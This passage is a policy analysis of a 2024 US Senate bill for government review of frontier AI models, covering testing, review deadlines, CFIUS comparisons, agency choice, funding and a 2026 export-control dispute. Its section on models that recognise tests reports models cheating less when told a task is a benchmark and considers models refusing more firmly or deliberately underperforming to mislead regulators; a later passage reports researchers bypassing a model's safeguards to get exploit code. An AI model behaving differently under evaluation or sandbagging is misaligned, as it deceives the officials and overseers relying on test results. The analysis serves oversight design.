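If the Office had set a limit of ten percentage points and applied it to the estimates from the hacking trial, the models would have failed on the easiest attack when novices used them and passed when technical people did. On the harder attacks, they would have passed with both groups. The bill refers only to "a person" without specifying their skill level, so the Under Secretary would have needed several pass marks for different dangers and kinds of user. The bill allows this because it calls for "rubrics" in the plural.

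Measuring small increases also takes many people. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 430 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, and about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Few developers could run trials of that size before every release, and an eight-week trial would add months to the schedule.

The Office would therefore probably have relied on written questions and automated tasks, which a developer can finish in days. It could have used occasional trials with people to interpret the scores, but the two biology studies suggest that the interpretation would have been rough. An official who had read only Zhang and colleagues would have set a much stricter limit than one who had read only Hong and colleagues.

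Neither study measures exactly what the bill would require. Their control groups had no language models, whereas the bill's baseline would let people use any model below the threshold. Some of the models that the other participants used may also have been below the threshold.

### Developers testing themselves

The developer would test its own model, and the Office would make the final evaluation using only the developer's results. MIRI had warned against this kind of testing when it objected to AI companies assessing their own work.

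A developer could get a reassuring result without lying. If a model solves a dangerous problem in 5% of attempts, a tester who asks once will probably see it fail, but one who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The result also depends on the tools and on the skill of the person using the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The Office would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of effort. Otherwise, two honest companies could report very different results for equally dangerous models.

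Developers would also see the questions. A developer could train its model to refuse those particular requests, or the questions could end up in the training data by accident. The Office could keep some questions secret, but then developers could not use them to test their own models. Some of the best questions about nuclear weapons or hacking might also be classified, and a small company may have nobody with the clearance to read them.

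The British government does more of the testing itself. By December 2025, AISI had been running government-led tests of leading models for two years, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Government testing makes it harder for a company to choose convenient methods, but it requires expert staff and access to the models.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary can check a developer's work during a review by demanding any "additional materials" that officials consider necessary. Officials could ask for complete records of the test and look for questions that the developer had asked only once or in an unhelpful way. They might also ask to use the model. A developer could argue that access is not a "material", but officials could reasonably reply that the evaluation must cover the model's parameters. This power applies only to reviews, so the Office could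 not use it to check results it had accepted without opening one.

Section 6 of the bill would let NIST, the standards agency, give developers and the Office technical assistance and advice on reducing the named risks. A university that had fine-tuned a large model would probably need this help more than OpenAI would. The bill would not require NIST to help anyone, only to report to Congress after a year on the assistance it had made available.

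### How quickly a test goes out of date

The hacking challenges from RAND's trial were a hard test for only a few months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs with little supervision. Using models publicly available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours, and those with AI had chatbots from 2025.

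If Congress had passed the bill on the day the senators introduced it, the evaluation would have been due in December 2025, while RAND's trial was still running. Officials could reasonably have chosen challenges like these, since almost no one could solve the harder ones. By spring 2026, the test would have been nearly useless. If one of the models that solved the challenges was below the compute threshold, the baseline would have been close to 100%, and no covered model could have added to it. If they were all above the threshold, most new models would have received the same alarming score, whether or not they were more dangerous than the last. Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing models against active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but such tests cost much more to build.

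The biology results may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models in the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could find a larger effect. Another laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), cautions against using one such result as a baseline for AI systems in general.

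The bill provides for regular reviews of the definition of a covered model but, surprisingly, does not require the Under Secretary to update the evaluation, the baseline or the rubrics. The Under Secretary could probably revise the test without a new law, and a competent one would do so at least once a year. But if the test changed often, a developer could prepare for one version during months of training and then face another just before release.

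### Models that recognize tests

An evaluation is useful only if a model behaves roughly the same way during the test as it does afterward, which is becoming harder to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations check a model's own conduct, not whether it could help someone make a weapon. A model that suspects it is being tested may also still behave normally.

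Some early evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested can change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated on a task in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

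Anthropic looked for the same problem inside Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result.

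A model that recognized the bill's evaluation as a test could mislead the Office in two ways. It might refuse dangerous requests more firmly than it would with the public, making its safeguards look better than they are. It might also deliberately give poor answers, making its added risk look smaller. Developers can check for the first problem by fine-tuning a copy of the model until it stops refusing, then running the test again. The second is harder to detect, but a sudden improvement after a little extra training would be a warning sign. The bill's provision for examining parameters would give the Office some basis for requiring both checks. Trials with human participants would also help, because weeks of questions from confused beginners are much closer to ordinary use than a list of exam questions.

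## From written notice to release or prohibition

Section 8(d) of the U.S. Senate text would have required a developer, after running the government's test, to notify the Under Secretary in writing and submit the results before release. The Under Secretary could then review the model and prohibit its release. The developer could respond by asking for another review, appealing to the Secretary of Commerce, or both.

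### The calendar

The Under Secretary "may" open a review after receiving a notice but does not have to. Officials would score the test results and check whether the developer had complied with the rest of the bill, but only the named risks could justify a prohibition. If officials found that a developer had ignored the cybersecurity standards, for example, they could fine it or ask the Attorney General to sue, but the Under Secretary could not prohibit the release on that ground.

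A review must end within 90 days of the Under Secretary accepting the notice. The Under Secretary then has five days to tell the developer the result, and must explain any prohibition. The table shows the deadlines for Birch, the imaginary model that excels at laboratory work, if the Under Secretary accepts its notice on March 1.

| Step | Day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The Under Secretary accepts the notice | 1 | March 1 |
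| The review ends | 90 | May 29 |
| The developer learns the result | 95 | June 3 |
| The Secretary decides an appeal filed on June 3 | About 185 | September 1 |
| The developer learns the result of a re-review requested on June 3 | About 190 | September 5 |
| The Secretary decides an appeal filed after a failed re-review | About 280 | December 4 |

A re-review suits a developer that has changed its model. The Under Secretary must grant the request and give it priority, and the developer can ask again after each new prohibition, without limit. A developer that thinks the Under Secretary made a mistake can instead appeal to the Secretary, who can confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate", without having to give reasons. The prohibition stays in force throughout. Only the developer can appeal, so if the Under Secretary allowed the release of a dangerous model,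 nobody could ask the Secretary to reconsider.

The bill does not define acceptance or set a deadline for it, so the start of the 90 days is not fixed. An Under Secretary who needed more time could delay it for weeks by calling a notice incomplete. Once the 90 days begin, nothing pauses them. Officials can demand additional materials, but if a developer took 60 days to produce them, officials would have only 30 days left to read them.

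The bill also does not specify what happens if a review runs late. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024) describes "a presumption of approval", but the bill does not contain that phrase or provide that a model is approved once the deadline passes. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that officials do not automatically lose a power by missing a deadline if Congress set no penalty for lateness. A prohibition issued on day 110 might therefore have been valid.

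### No duty to wait

The developer would not have had to wait for any of these dates. Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, and Section 8(d) requires a test, a notice and the results. No other provision restricts the timing of a release, so a developer could have emailed its notice and released the model an hour later, before anyone at the Office had read it.

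The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, since they titled section 5(d) "Pre-Deployment Review" and Senator Angus King described a "90-day window" for examining a model's safeguards. One sentence imposing a waiting period would have closed the gap. Congress has written waiting periods into other laws, including the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the antitrust authorities and then usually wait 30 days before completing it.

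The Secretary of Commerce could also have closed this gap by regulation. Section 8(e) lets the Secretary set "timelines for the requirements under this section", and the notice is one of those requirements, so a rule could have required developers to send it at least 95 days before release. If a company had challenged the rule as a temporary ban that Congress had chosen not to enact, the rule would probably have survived, because a deadline for a notice is plainly a timeline. But the Secretary did not have to issue such a rule.

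The lack of a waiting period would have done limited damage in the case of a model that runs on its developer's servers. If Birch's developer released it on March 1 and the Under Secretary prohibited it on June 3, the developer would have to shut down public access, because providing access to a model counts as deploying it. That would end the public's exposure after three months.

An open-weight release would be different, because a prohibition in June could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Even a thorough review completed on time would then be useless. Some developers pause between announcing a model and publishing its parameters, but the pause might be shorter than the review. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing it, while the bill allowed the Office 90 days.

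The gap also rewards less cautious companies. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to tell a developer that a review has begun, or that there won't be one. If two companies give notice on the same day, the more cautious one might wait until June 3 for a letter the Under Secretary has no duty to send, while the other starts selling its model in March.

A model that got through review would also be hard to stop later. The Under Secretary can open a review only after receiving a notice and must finish it within 90 days of accepting that notice. If researchers found in August that Birch was far more dangerous than its test had shown, the Under Secretary would have no clear way to open a new review unless the developer sent a new notice. This is true even of a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer could quickly switch off.

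### How CFIUS works

The sponsors described their review as "similar to CFIUS", the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury leads. CFIUS works under an amendment to the Defense Production Act, the law Biden used for his reporting requirements.

The buyer and seller normally send the committee a joint notice. The committee has 45 days to review the deal and can take another 45 to investigate it. If it finds a risk it cannot resolve, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The process therefore takes up to 105 days, close to the bill's 95, or up to 120 in extraordinary circumstances.

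CFIUS has a gap similar to the bill's. Companies must report certain sensitive deals at least 30 days before completing them, but most notices are voluntary, and the companies may legally go ahead without waiting. They usually wait because the government can make them undo the deal. The Chinese company Kunlun bought Grindr, a dating app, without asking CFIUS first. The committee later pressed Kunlun to sell the app, which it did in 2020.

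The sponsors may have expected the same fear to keep AI developers waiting. It might have worked for hosted models, because companies don't want to sign up customers for a service they may soon have to close. But it would not deter a developer that released open weights so that its model would spread, since the model would already have spread before any prohibition. CFIUS can also suspend a deal during its review if the deal appears to threaten national security, while the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to temporarily stop a release.

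The biggest difference is that CFIUS negotiates with the companies. Presidents rarely prohibit a deal, because the companies usually accept conditions or withdraw first. For instance, the government may require a buyer to store Americans' data in the United States or to keep its foreign managers out of a sensitive factory. Companies can reach an agreement even after a prohibition. In January 2025 Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. In June Trump allowed it, after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over some of U.S. Steel's major decisions.

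The bill does not provide for conditional approval. Cedar, the imaginary model that finds and exploits software flaws, shows the problem this creates. Officials applying the framework would have licensed it only for vetted customers. Under the bill, its developer might send a notice explaining that forty power companies and software makers will use it. The Under Secretary can prohibit the release, which leaves the forty without a useful defensive tool, or allow it, which does not clearly oblige the developer to stop at forty. The developer could open Cedar to the public a month later and argue that it had already given notice. Officials could reply that each wider release is a new deployment and needs a new test, but then each new customer might also require one.

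Officials could have bargained informally. The Under Secretary might tell Cedar's developer that a prohibition is coming unless it changes its plans. The re-review process seems to encourage this, since the Under Secretary can attach technical feedback to a prohibition. But the bill contains no way to enforce a promise made in such a conversation. An Under Secretary who can't rely on promises has to judge each model by the worst way its developer might release it. This would probably have led to more prohibitions than a system with conditions, even though the bill was meant to please the industry.

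### Who has to prove what

Suppose the tests of Birch's filter are inconclusive. The developer's staff got past it in two of 3,000 attempts. The Office's experts suspect that a skilled attacker would succeed much more often, but haven't shown it.

Under the bill, this doubt would not be enough to keep Birch off the market, because the Under Secretary can prohibit the release only after determining that Birch poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the named kinds to national security. Under a license, the developer would have to satisfy officials that the safeguards are sufficient.

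The Office would have to make this finding mainly from the developer's own evidence. Birch's developer has a reason to stop testing once it has met the minimum, because each further test could only give the Under Secretary grounds for a prohibition. A drug company seeking a license, by contrast, has good reason to run another trial if the first was unclear.

The Office could have used its rubrics to shift much of the burden of proof back to developers. The bill requires rubrics for judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, which is very close to the framework's question for a license. A rubric could provide that a filter fails unless the developer shows that it stops at least 9,999 out of 10,000 skilled attempts. Birch's developer could not show that with 3,000 attempts, so its safeguards would be insufficient by definition. Its lawyers would object that missing evidence of safety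 is not evidence of risk. That objection would have some force because Congress had chosen a prohibition over a license, and the bill sets no standard of proof that would settle the dispute. Depending on how strict the rubrics were, an Under Secretary could have run something like a licensing system or done little more than collect filings.

### Penalties and the courts

The Under Secretary must fine anyone who breaks the bill's rules but can choose any amount up to $1 million a day, so a hospital that forgot to report overnight fine-tuning could be fined less than a large company. The maximum is not much of a deterrent for the largest developers. A company that released a model without notice and reported it 95 days later would owe at most $95 million, when the cost of training frontier models was already heading toward billions.

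The prison term of up to 10 years applies only to a person who knowingly deploys a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. A developer that runs the test, sends the notice and releases the model despite a prohibition therefore commits a serious crime. If it skipped the test and published the same model without telling anyone, it would face only the daily fine and a possible lawsuit from the Attorney General, because there would be no prohibition to violate. The bill thus treats avoiding review more leniently than openly defying its outcome, even though avoidance is the worse offense against a system of review.

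A developer that lied about its results could still go to prison, because a separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly deceive the government about an important matter.

The bill does not mention judicial review, but developers could still have gone to court. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally lets people challenge a final agency decision unless Congress has ruled it out. A judge would have asked whether the Under Secretary had followed the law, considered the evidence and explained the decision sensibly. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions, so a well-explained prohibition would have been hard to overturn.

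A developer might have been able to sue without first appealing to the Secretary. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency can require an internal appeal before a lawsuit only if a statute requires one, or if the agency's own rules require one and suspend the decision in the meantime. The bill says only that a developer "may" appeal. If the Under Secretary had made the appeal compulsory by regulation, the prohibition would have had to be suspended for up to 90 days while the Secretary considered it. An open-weight developer could have released the model's weights within a few minutes of the suspension.

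The CFIUS statute, by contrast, exempts the president's decisions from judicial review, although a federal appeals court ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. The sponsors copied neither the exemption nor the right to see the evidence. Leaving out that right would have mattered more for AI, because an explanation involving pathogens or nuclear weapons might be largely classified. The developer would then have struggled to work out what to fix before asking for a re-review.

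### Later proposals

In 2026 several people in Washington proposed a similar power, and they disagreed mostly about who should bear the burden of proof. Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government access to a model 45 days before its release. Whatever officials may do with their findings, the bill sets a fixed period before release, which the 2024 bill did not. That period is half as long as the 2024 bill's review but longer than the 30 days in Trump's voluntary order.

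In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger measure, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Their draft would impose a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

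Reuters added a few days later that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. This would put more of the burden on developers than the 2024 bill did. An official who was unsure about Birch's filter could ask the developer to justify it. A weak answer would count against the company, but the negotiators had not settled whether it would be enough to block a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the negotiators had published no text and were arguing over who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them, which would avoid the 2024 bill's reliance on developers' own results.

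Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. In June, the company had called for "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments" in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It then gave some congressional offices a draft, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Commerce would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. To be blocked, a model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger must also come from a biological weapon,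 a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The last of these improves on the 2024 bill, which largely ignored loss of control. But the word "imminent" could exclude most of the cases that a review before release is meant to catch. Suppose officials prove that anyone can get past Birch's filter in ten minutes and that an amateur could then make a dangerous virus, but they know of nobody who is planning to. The Under Secretary could prohibit Birch under the 2024 bill. A judge applying Anthropic's draft could reasonably conclude that the risk is grave but not imminent, and let the release go ahead. Anthropic's own policy paper in June had used a looser test, defining a catastrophic risk as one that was "foreseeable and material" (Anthropic, 2026).

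The draft would also give the judge few reasons to side with the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that even a successful petition would at first suspend the model for only 45 days. The draft's penalties were still blanks or figures in brackets.

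Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the comparison weakened Cimino's case. In a workplace emergency, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wanted the same sequence for AI, in which the government stops the model at once and the developer can then challenge the decision in court.

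Mowshowitz is right, at least for open weights, that the government should be able to act before a hearing. If it has to win a hearing first, the developer can publish the weights while the lawyers are still preparing. A mistaken prohibition would cost the company some weeks of sales, which is a real loss, but a judge can end it. A fast hearing after the decision would address Cimino's worry about abuse better than a high bar before it.

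The table lists the proposals that include a power to stop a release, ordered from those that would require the least of the government to those that would require the most. The Senate draft's position is a guess because its terms were still changing.

| Proposal | Who can stop a release | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, April 2024 | The oversight agency | The developer fails to show sufficient safeguards |
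| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government, subject to a court challenge | Officials judge the model unsafe and may ask the developer for proof of reasonable steps |
| The bill, December 2024 | The Under Secretary | The Office finds insufficiently mitigated risks to national security |
| Anthropic's draft, September 2026 | A federal judge | Commerce proves a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe |

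### The veto point and the cost of delay

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that worked on catastrophic risks, welcomed the 2024 bill the day after the senators introduced it. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He praised it for combining business-friendly features, such as the 90-day deadline, with fines and possible prison terms.

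The group had earlier wanted much more. Its own model legislation, which Mowshowitz went through in *RTFB*, included a dedicated regulator with emergency powers. Its praise for a milder bill was therefore praise for a compromise, and Green-Lowe overstated both how much security the bill would provide and how little it would hinder innovation. The bill would provide less security than he suggested because a developer could release its model before the review had begun. The same gap was also part of the reason the bill would hinder innovation so little, since developers would not have to wait for the review.

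Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the opposing case about a different bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes Ball describing it as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", meaning a step where one actor can stop the whole process. Ball's own draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025), relies on transparency and ordinary liability law instead.

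The objection applies less strongly to the 2024 bill. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have blocked a release until officials approved it, and it asked the Energy Department to collect data on threats to jobs, competition and civil liberties as well as on catastrophes. The 2024 bill let a release go ahead unless officials prohibited it, and it allowed them to consider only five dangers. The fine in the 2025 bill was $1 million a day, which the 2024 bill set only as a maximum.

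Still, the Under Secretary would have held a veto, and a government could misuse it. An official might threaten a company with a long review to get a favor, and the lack of conditions, published standards of proof and a quick route to court would have made that threat more effective. But a government can exercise a veto without such a law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export restrictions against Anthropic. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a formal power open to rapid challenge in court would be better than an improvised one.

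The cost of delay is easier to estimate than the cost of abuse. The research group METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that this figure doubles every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. If a developer waits for d days, the time horizon of the newest models grows in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(d/110)

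The factor is about 1.8 for a 95-day wait, about 3.3 for a model that fails its first review and passes the second on day 190, and nearly 6 for one that is approved only on a final appeal around day 280. If a leading model could handle a 20-hour task when its developer sent the notice, after 95 days it would enter a market where the best models could handle tasks of about 36 hours.

This overstates the commercial damage if everyone has to wait. Two American companies that each lose 95 days keep their relative positions, though customers get both models later. Companies outside the review would gain, such as developers of models below the compute threshold and foreign developers that ignored the law. Voluntary caution can cause nearly as long a delay, as with Anthropic's two-month wait after its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

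Rapid progress also makes review more useful, because a model that handles tasks twice as long as its predecessor's is more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. A sensible waiting period would therefore be short for most models and long for a few. The bill already allowed the Under Secretary to finish a review early or not open one. It could also have barred release until the Under Secretary decided whether to open a review, and required that decision within, say, ten days. A model like Alder, which has no dangerous abilities, could then have gone on sale in the second week of March, while Birch would have waited until June.

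## Which agency would hold the power

The framework gave Congress four options for the body that would grant licenses. Whichever one Congress chose, its staff should combine skilled AI scientists and engineers with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend. The bill gave the licensing power to the Commerce Department. In June 2026 that department used an older law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, so the bill's procedure can be compared with a real case.

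### The four candidates

An *interagency body* modeled on CFIUS would draw on specialists from many departments and keep those departments in touch, according to the framework text in AGORA. The government's virologists mostly work for health agencies, its weapon designers for the national laboratories and its best hackers for the National Security Agency (NSA). A committee could have all of them review the same test results. But its members would have other jobs, and any of them could slow a decision.

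With nobody in charge, coordination went badly in the spring of 2026. According to IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, the White House hastily assembled a task force after companies released Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. Weeks later CISA, the agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. A permanent committee would have done better than the improvised task force, but it would still have needed people who could test a model.

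The framework suggested using two Commerce Department agencies. NIST writes technical standards and could design the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security already grants export licenses, investigates companies and punishes them. Combining the two is harder than the framework makes it seem, because NIST depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, and they may tell it less if an enforcement office in the same department can read their answers. Commerce also has the job of promoting American business, which could conflict with regulating it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety.

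The *Energy Department* offered expertise in high-performance computing, long experience with classified information, and the national laboratories, which employ the people who design nuclear weapons. It could therefore write secret questions about those weapons and judge a model's answers. It has much less experience regulating what companies may sell, and its best-known product rules set energy-efficiency standards for refrigerators and other appliances.

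The senators suggested a *new agency* because, they wrote, frontier models pose "novel risks that do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". A new agency would have no older mission to distract it, but it would start with no staff. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the bureau did not open until 2011 and had no Senate-confirmed director until 2013. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), Congress also could not protect the head of an AI agency from dismissal by the president if the agency had a single director and substantial executive power.

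| | Interagency body | Commerce | Energy | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Broad but borrowed | Standards and AI testing | Nuclear science and computing | None until it hires |
| Access to secrets | Good, through its members | Limited | Excellent | Has to be built |
| Enforcement experience | Through its members | Strong in export control | Weak over software | None |
| Speed of setup | Moderate | Fast | Fast for testing | Slow |
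| Exposure to political control | Spread over several departments | One secretary | One secretary | Depends on what the courts allow |

The Department of Energy looks best suited to testing, and the Department of Commerce to making companies comply with the results. A sensible law could have divided the work this way. The bill partly did so, but it left every important decision to Commerce.

### An office with borrowed staff

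The U.S. Senate bill has no provision for anyone to run the Office before the Senate confirms an Under Secretary. The Under Secretary must have "experience and expertise in national security" but needs no background in AI. That experience suits an official who has to weigh threats, but an Under Secretary without an AI background might have to rely on staff to judge whether a test result was meaningful.

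The staff must include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemistry is missing from the list, although chemical weapons are one of the five named risks. The Under Secretary could add it.

The bill borrows from the interagency option by requiring eight bodies to lend the Office at least one employee each for at least a year. They are the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, the Bureau of Industry and Security, NIST, the National Nuclear Security Administration, CISA, and the NSA. These eight bodies represent only five departments, because NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security are part of Commerce, the National Nuclear Security Administration is part of Energy, CISA is part of Homeland Security, and the NSA is part of Defense. CFIUS also includes the State and Justice Departments, which the bill omits and which would have been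 useful if a foreign developer ignored a prohibition.

Lending staff also doesn't give the other departments a vote. CFIUS works by consensus, so a department that objects can send a case to more senior officials. Under the bill, the Under Secretary consults the other agencies on a review only "as the Under Secretary determines appropriate". If the Energy Department thought a model was dangerous and the Under Secretary disagreed, Energy could do little except complain to the White House. An agency also has little reason to lend its best virologist for a year to an office it doesn't control.

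The Office could hire up to 50 people outside the civil service laws, which was probably the bill's most useful staffing provision. The Under Secretary could skip the usual hiring procedure and pay them more than the ordinary federal scale allowed. The maximum on that scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025, according to IFP, far below what a leading AI company pays an experienced researcher.

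The same clause lets the Under Secretary dismiss them without regard to those laws. One of the 50 who concluded that a well-connected company's model was dangerous could be fired the same day, whereas an ordinary civil servant would have some protection. Congress could have kept the higher pay and fast hiring while requiring a stated reason for dismissal.

When the senators wrote the bill, Commerce already had a team that tested advanced models, NIST's AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025). The institute would have kept a supporting role, leaving the department with two groups recruiting from the same small pool of experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay about a later House bill, argues that starting a new office instead of making more use of CAISI makes tight deadlines harder to meet. The objection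 also applies to the 2024 bill, which set a one-year deadline for the test.

### Whether $50 million was enough

The bill authorizes $50 million for the Office, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending law. The bill does not specify a year for the funding, so it is unclear whether the $50 million is an annual or one-time amount.

The difference is large. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee, including overhead, at about $350,000 a year. The 50 special hires would therefore cost:

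50 × $350,000 = $17.5 million a year

With $50 million a year, the Office could pay the 50 staff and have $32.5 million left for other staff, computing and contractors. If the $50 million had to last three years, the Office would have about $16.7 million a year, less than the $17.5 million needed to pay the 50.

CAISI is a useful comparison because it does much of the technical work that the Office would have needed. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and the administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year at $28 million. IFP's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. At $350,000 each, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees, leaving nothing for computing or support staff, so the real team must be smaller unless other agencies lend it people. IFP estimates that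 CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its present duties and $84 million to do all of them.

By that measure, $50 million a year would have bought a respectable office. Its workload can be estimated from Epoch AI's projection that the number of models above the compute threshold would rise from about 10 to about 30 during 2026. If each of those 20 new models led to a 90-day review, the average number of reviews open at any time would be:

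20 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 5

If half of the 50 special hires worked on reviews and the rest on tests and standards, each review would have about five people. They could check a developer's own results on five kinds of danger but would struggle to repeat the tests. They could not also handle notices from every hospital and university that wanted to share a large model it had fine-tuned.

Overseeing the identity checks on cloud providers' foreign customers would have strained the Office more, because the senators had budgeted for scientists to review models, not for staff to police the cloud industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security spends much more than $50 million on enforcing export controls alone. According to S&P Global (2026), it had $122 million for enforcement and was asking Congress for $301 million.

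The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would write CAISI into law. It would authorize $100 million a year for three years, or $300 million in total, according to *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (Your AI Reference, 2026). That exceeds IFP's full estimate. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), so the funding was part of a much more contested bargain.

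CAISI has support in the White House and Congress. In January 2026 FedScoop (2026) quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, telling Obernolte that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". On June 25 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to give the center a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Gates and Szakal's budget table shows House appropriators cutting NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $725.4 million for 2027. An extra $100 million for CAISI would be hard to find, regardless of what another committee had authorized.

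### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, requiring it to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, even to the company's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic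 could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials and the company gave different accounts of the reason. Anthropic wrote that evening that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

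Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's attitude, saying that its response to the weakness had damaged the government's trust. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see how CAISI's technical assessment could have justified shutting down the model. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve this.

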